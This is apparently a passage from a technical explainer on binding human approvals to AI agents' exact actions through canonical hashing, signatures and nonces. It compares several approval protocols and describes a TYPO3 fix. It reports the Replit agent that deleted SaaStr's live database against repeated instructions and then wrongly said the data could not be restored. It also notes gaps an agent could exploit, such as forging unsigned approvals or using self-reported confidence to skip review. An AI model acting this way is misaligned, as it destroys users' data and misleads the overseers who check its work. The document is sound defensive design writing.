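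The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that results may differ between versions and types of computer even if the user starts with the same random numbers. Users can select repeatable methods for many operations, but these are often slower and don't guarantee matching results on different hardware.

Training can be repeated exactly on different hardware at a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate at higher precision than the final result needed and record how it rounded certain numbers. An auditor with a different type of graphics processor then followed the same rounding decisions. This method exactly reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image model and of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, across three types of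 Nvidia processor.

Those models are tiny by current standards, and the auditor has to repeat the training, so a full check takes about as much computation as the original run. A company could do this for a small model or a short round of further training, but hardly for its largest models. A match would also show only that the weights came from the stated data and code. If someone had planted harmful examples in the data, every auditor would reproduce the same harmful model.

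## Binding approval to a single agent action

A payment, an email or a database deletion has no commit that an approval can refer to. In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a coding platform, wiped a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Afterward, the agent wrongly said that nobody could restore the data.

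*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, uses the case to show which safeguards were missing. The freeze was only an instruction, the same credentials worked on the test and live databases, and no person saw the exact change before it ran. A coding tool's permission prompts don't solve this for a program that runs unattended, because nobody is there to answer them and the tool's rules don't cover calls the program itself makes. The program's developers have to build the approval step.

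The published pattern for such a step is:

1. Software writes out the full proposed action in canonical form, one agreed way of writing data as bytes.
2. It computes the digest of those bytes.
3. A display generated from the same data shows the action to the approver.
4. The approver signs the digest together with an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that identifies this one approval. A passkey can make the signature.
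5. Just before acting, the executor (the software that carries out the action) recomputes the digest and checks the signature, the expiry time and any conditions the approval depends on.
6. The executor marks the approval as used and carries out the action.

### One way to write each action

Agents usually describe actions in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. These two lines describe the same payment:

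- `{"payee": "Ana", "amount": 400.0}`
- `{"amount":400,"payee":"Ana"}`

Their bytes differ, so their digests do too. RFC 8785, the standard canonical form for JSON, sorts the names, removes unnecessary spaces and writes each number in one way, which turns the first line into the second. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for recording agents' actions, explains that the same inputs then give the same digest in any programming language.

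RFC 8785 standardises how software writes data, but not what the data mean. For example, "17:40−05:00" and "22:40Z" can refer to the same moment but have different digests. Lists keep their order, so listing the same two students in reverse order also changes the digest. The Acta draft avoids this for one of its lists by sorting it before computing the digest.

*Faramesh* (2026) proposes a canonical form that goes further by making equivalent actions look identical, whichever agent framework produced them. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does some of this by converting file paths to their full form and email addresses to lower case.

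If the software fails to recognise that two descriptions describe the same action, someone has to approve it again. Treating two different actions as the same is more dangerous, because approval of one then covers the other. For instance, converting file names to lower case would be a mistake on Linux, where `Report.txt` and `report.txt` can be different files.

### Publishing a make-up quiz

In UT Austin's worked example, an agent prepares to publish a make-up quiz on Canvas, an online course system. The request names:

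| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Publish a make-up quiz |
| Course and quiz | 1451193 and 9912 |
| Students | 44301 |
| Opens | 14 October 2026, 17:40 |
| Closes | 14 October 2026, 18:30 |
| Questions | A SHA-256 digest beginning b21 |
| Preconditions | No attempts so far, and the quiz is unpublished |

The approval contains the digest of this whole request, the approver's identity, a nonce and an expiry time 15 minutes after issue. The request includes a digest of the questions, so the approval covers their exact wording without including the text itself.

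The next table applies the lecture's checks to changes that might follow the approval. It assumes that the software uses RFC 8785.

| What happens next | Still valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a second student | No | The request's digest changes |
| The agent moves the closing time to 19:30 | No | The request's digest changes |
| Someone edits a question but not the request | No | The questions no longer match b21 |
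| The student starts the quiz, or someone publishes it | No | A precondition is no longer true |
| Fifteen minutes pass | No | The approval has expired |
| The program submits the approval again | No | The executor has already used the nonce |
| Software reorders the fields in the request | Yes | The canonical form is the same |
| Someone doubles the quiz's weight in the course grade | Yes | Neither the request nor the preconditions mention it |

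In the third and fourth rows, the request is unchanged, so comparing its digest isn't enough. The executor also has to hash the questions again and check the quiz's current state in Canvas.

The last row shows that an approval protects only what the designer chose to include, but including more makes approvals go stale more often. In a similar exercise from the lecture, a tool is about to publish grades for 120 students, and one score changes after approval. If the approval covers a single hash of the score file, the change voids it for all 120 students. Approving each student's grade separately would void only the approval for the changed grade, but the instructor would have to give 120 approvals.

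When a check fails, UT Austin has the program stop, report the reason and the current state, and prepare a new request without carrying it out. If the approver is unavailable, the program can't treat that as permission. After a successful action, the program writes a receipt and compares it with what happened in Canvas, because the agent's report isn't evidence. Such a receipt would have helped SaaStr when the agent wrongly said the data were lost.

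The sample approval in the lecture is unsigned, so an agent that can write to the database of approvals could create one itself.

### Why each approval needs a nonce

Two identical actions have identical digests. If a manager approves a €400 payment to Ana in the morning and an identical one in the afternoon, the digest alone can't show whether the second payment has its own approval or reuses the first. Each approval therefore contains a different nonce, and the executor accepts each approval only once.

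The executor has to check the nonce and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the executor could both find the approval unused and each pay Ana €800. Two payment servers that keep separate lists of used approvals could also each accept the same approval once, so they need to share one list.

Single-use approvals also complicate recovery from a failure. Suppose the executor marks the approval as used, sends the payment and loses its connection before the bank replies. The old approval no longer works, but asking for a new one could lead to a second payment. A person or the software first has to check with the bank whether the original payment went through.

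### Four designs compared

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that sits between an agent and its tools and allows each call, refuses it or requires approval. The toolkit's decision record 0030 describes how approval works, and Kodathala and colleagues tested it.

The other three designs are at an early stage. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a signed receipt for approvals. The document is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has not adopted. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) present *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a working draft of a protocol for recording shared work between people and agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is at version 0.2, according to its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

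| Design | What it hashes | Who signs | Who can verify | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, decision record 0030 | The whole action | Not stated in Kodathala and colleagues' comparison | The toolkit, and other software that writes numbers the same way | The toolkit refuses the action |
| Schrock's receipts (draft) | The action, and then the details of the approval | The approver, normally with their own key | Anyone with the receipt and the trusted public keys, even offline | The verifier returns "REFUSE" |
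| CHAP (draft) | Each artifact and each log entry | The participant, if the workspace uses signatures | Anyone with access to the log and the participants' keys | The coordinating server rejects a message with a bad signature or a broken link to the log |
| Agent Payments Protocol, version 0.2 | The merchant's signed checkout | The user, or an agent within limits the user signed | The merchant checks the purchase, and payment companies check the payment | The merchant returns a receipt with an error |

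Microsoft's design follows the pattern closely. Changing any part of the action after approval changes the digest, each approval works once, and advice from a language model can't replace a required human approval. Its weakness is that the toolkit writes numbers in Python's format, which gives 400.0 where RFC 8785 gives 400. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would get a different digest in a verifier written in another language. The mismatch is safe in that it makes the verifier reject a good approval rather than accept a bad one, but it could prevent an outside auditor from confirming a genuine approval.

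Schrock's draft includes the most information in the signed approval. In its example, an agent asks to release a $2.4 million wire transfer, and the approval is valid for 15 minutes. The approver signs a record containing the action's digest, the digest of the company's approval policy and the address of the service that may act on the approval. An approval meant for a test system is therefore invalid on the live one. If the company changes its policy to require a third approver, approvals signed under the old policy also become invalid.

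When an action needs two approvers, both sign the same random value for that attempt. Otherwise, someone could combine one approver's signature from a failed attempt on Monday with the other's from Tuesday, although the two never agreed at the same time. Approvers also sign refusals, so an auditor can see who refused.

The draft allows three results. "SATISFIED" means the evidence passes, "REFUSE" means something definitely doesn't match, and "INDETERMINATE" means the verifier couldn't complete a check, for example because the list of revoked keys was unavailable. "INDETERMINATE" never counts as a pass. Even "SATISFIED" is only evidence, and the service that controls the money still has to decide whether to release it.

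A receipt can be checked years later without contacting the company that issued it. Schrock says this check doesn't show that the approver's key is still trusted, that no other system used the same approval, that the approver understood the action, or that the action took place. The software is also new, and the procedure for checking an approval before the action runs has one reference implementation and 27 test cases, all from the same project.

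CHAP focuses more on recording the decision than on controlling what runs. It works well for the common case where a reviewer wants to change the proposal instead of just accepting or refusing it. In its example, a reviewer rewrites an agent's reply to a customer whose order arrived broken. CHAP records the digest of the agent's draft, the edits, the final text and the reviewer's reason. Other tools carry out the action, so the program that sends the email still has to check that it is sending the final text and not the draft.

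The Agent Payments Protocol has the merchant sign the checkout, including the items and the price, before the user approves it. The user's approval contains a hash of that signed document. If the agent then presents the approval with a different basket, the hashes don't match and the merchant refuses the purchase. The display where the user approves the checkout must not rely on a language model. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to carry these approvals in a wider shopping protocol, requires RFC 8785 for all JSON data.

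The approval serves much the same purpose as dynamic linking in European payments, but it covers what the user is buying as well as the amount and the payee.

### How TYPO3 developers fixed an incomplete check

Existing software often falls short of these designs. In their October 2026 audit of agent software, Kodathala and colleagues could measure eight approval mechanisms. Three limited execution to what the approver had approved, one did so partly, and four did not.

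TYPO3's decision record *ADR-132* (9 August 2026) describes two faults in an extension that runs AI agents in TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites. The extension pauses when an agent proposes a tool call that needs approval. Its developers had already added a digest of the proposed calls, so that nobody could approve an outdated proposal.

The first fault was that only the main approval page compared the digest. A second interface, a playground for trying out tools, accepted just the run's identifier and a yes or no. A reviewer using it could therefore approve calls it had never displayed.

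Even the main page made the comparison too early, before the click took control of the run. Suppose two administrators both click "approve" on a proposal to correct a page title, and both clicks pass the comparison. The first click takes control of the run, the agent corrects the title, and the run pauses again with a proposal to delete the page. The second click could then take control and approve the deletion.

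The developers moved the comparison into one component. Both interfaces now send it the digest with the decision. The component takes control of the run, then loads the current proposal and compares the digests, so it checks the same calls it is about to execute. It refuses a decision that has no digest or the wrong one, and returns the run to the queue for another review.

The second fault was that when the software couldn't save the record of an approval, it logged a warning and continued. An agent could therefore carry out an approved deletion without any record of who had approved it. Now, a call that can change data doesn't run until the software has saved the approval. This includes calls to any tool the software doesn't recognise.

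The developers made two exceptions. Calls that only read data can continue if recording fails, since they change nothing. A refusal also takes effect even if the software can't record it, because blocking the refusal would leave the dangerous call waiting for someone else to approve. Without that record, it may be impossible to find out later who refused.

They also left the agent's conversation out of the digest. It changes every round, so including it would have made every approval stale. One approval still covers all the calls in a turn, so an administrator can't accept a title correction and refuse a deletion if the agent proposes them together.

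### Standing approvals

Some agents let a user choose "always allow" instead of approving one action. This standing approval covers future actions that nobody has seen, so it is deliberately not bound to a single action's digest.

The main reason to allow this is, again, the limit on reviewers' time. If only two of an agent's 200 daily requests could do real harm, the approver would do better to read those two properly. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* makes a similar argument, warning that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets a serious decision through unchecked. UT Austin suggests these defaults:

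| Kind of action | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect files or logs | Automatic |
| Reversible and local | Edit a private copy, run tests | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Reversible and shared | Open a draft pull request | Notify someone |
| External, with consequences | Send an email, publish grades, deploy software | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a master key | Two people approve, or someone uses an emergency procedure |

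The drawback of standing approvals is that the agent chooses which permitted actions to take, so the approver has to consider the worst thing the agent could do within the limits, not just the action on the screen. If a rule allows refunds of up to €50 but doesn't limit their number, an agent could issue 1,000 of them and pay out €50,000.

For a safer standing approval, Kodathala and colleagues require every detail of an action to match what the person approved, except for fields that the approval explicitly leaves open within a stated range. They also require a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. With a limit of 20 refunds, the worst case falls to €1,000. The approval is bound to a rule instead of a single action, and the approver can sign a separate digest of the terms so that the agent can't widen them later.

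The Agent Payments Protocol lets users authorize a purchase they won't be present for by signing a set of limits, such as running shoes for no more than €100, along with the agent's public key. The agent later signs the actual purchase, and the merchant checks it against the limits. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

The protocol also forbids the agent from using the same limits for another purchase unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule only works if the agent obeys it, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. Protection would be better if the payment company kept its own count of purchases.

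Some people argue that agents should earn more freedom by building a good track record. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, suggests turning repeated approvals into rules that allow the action automatically. CHAP does this more gradually, starting an agent in shadow mode, where the system records its output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, the system can deliver the output, but someone reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines what needs review. CHAP's sample rule for moving up requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, a limited rate of human corrections and a person's agreement.

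A good record is useful evidence, but it only covers situations the agent has already encountered. After fifty harmless emails, a reviewer still knows little about what the agent will do when an incoming message contains instructions from an attacker.

The measure of risk may also come from the agent itself. In CHAP's sample policy for production mode, a less critical task can skip human review if the model reports confidence of at least 0.85. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence score is self-reported and make no claim about what a given value means. An overconfident or compromised model could therefore exempt its own work from review. A policy based on an action's possible effects, such as the amount of money or number of recipients involved, doesn't depend on the model's reported confidence.

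Standing approvals make the most sense for frequent actions that people can easily undo. *ADR 011* (2026), a decision record from the Western Australian Government, requires explicit human approval for high-impact actions. A standing approval for an action such as deleting a company's backups would save little time because the action is rare, and a single mistake could be permanent.
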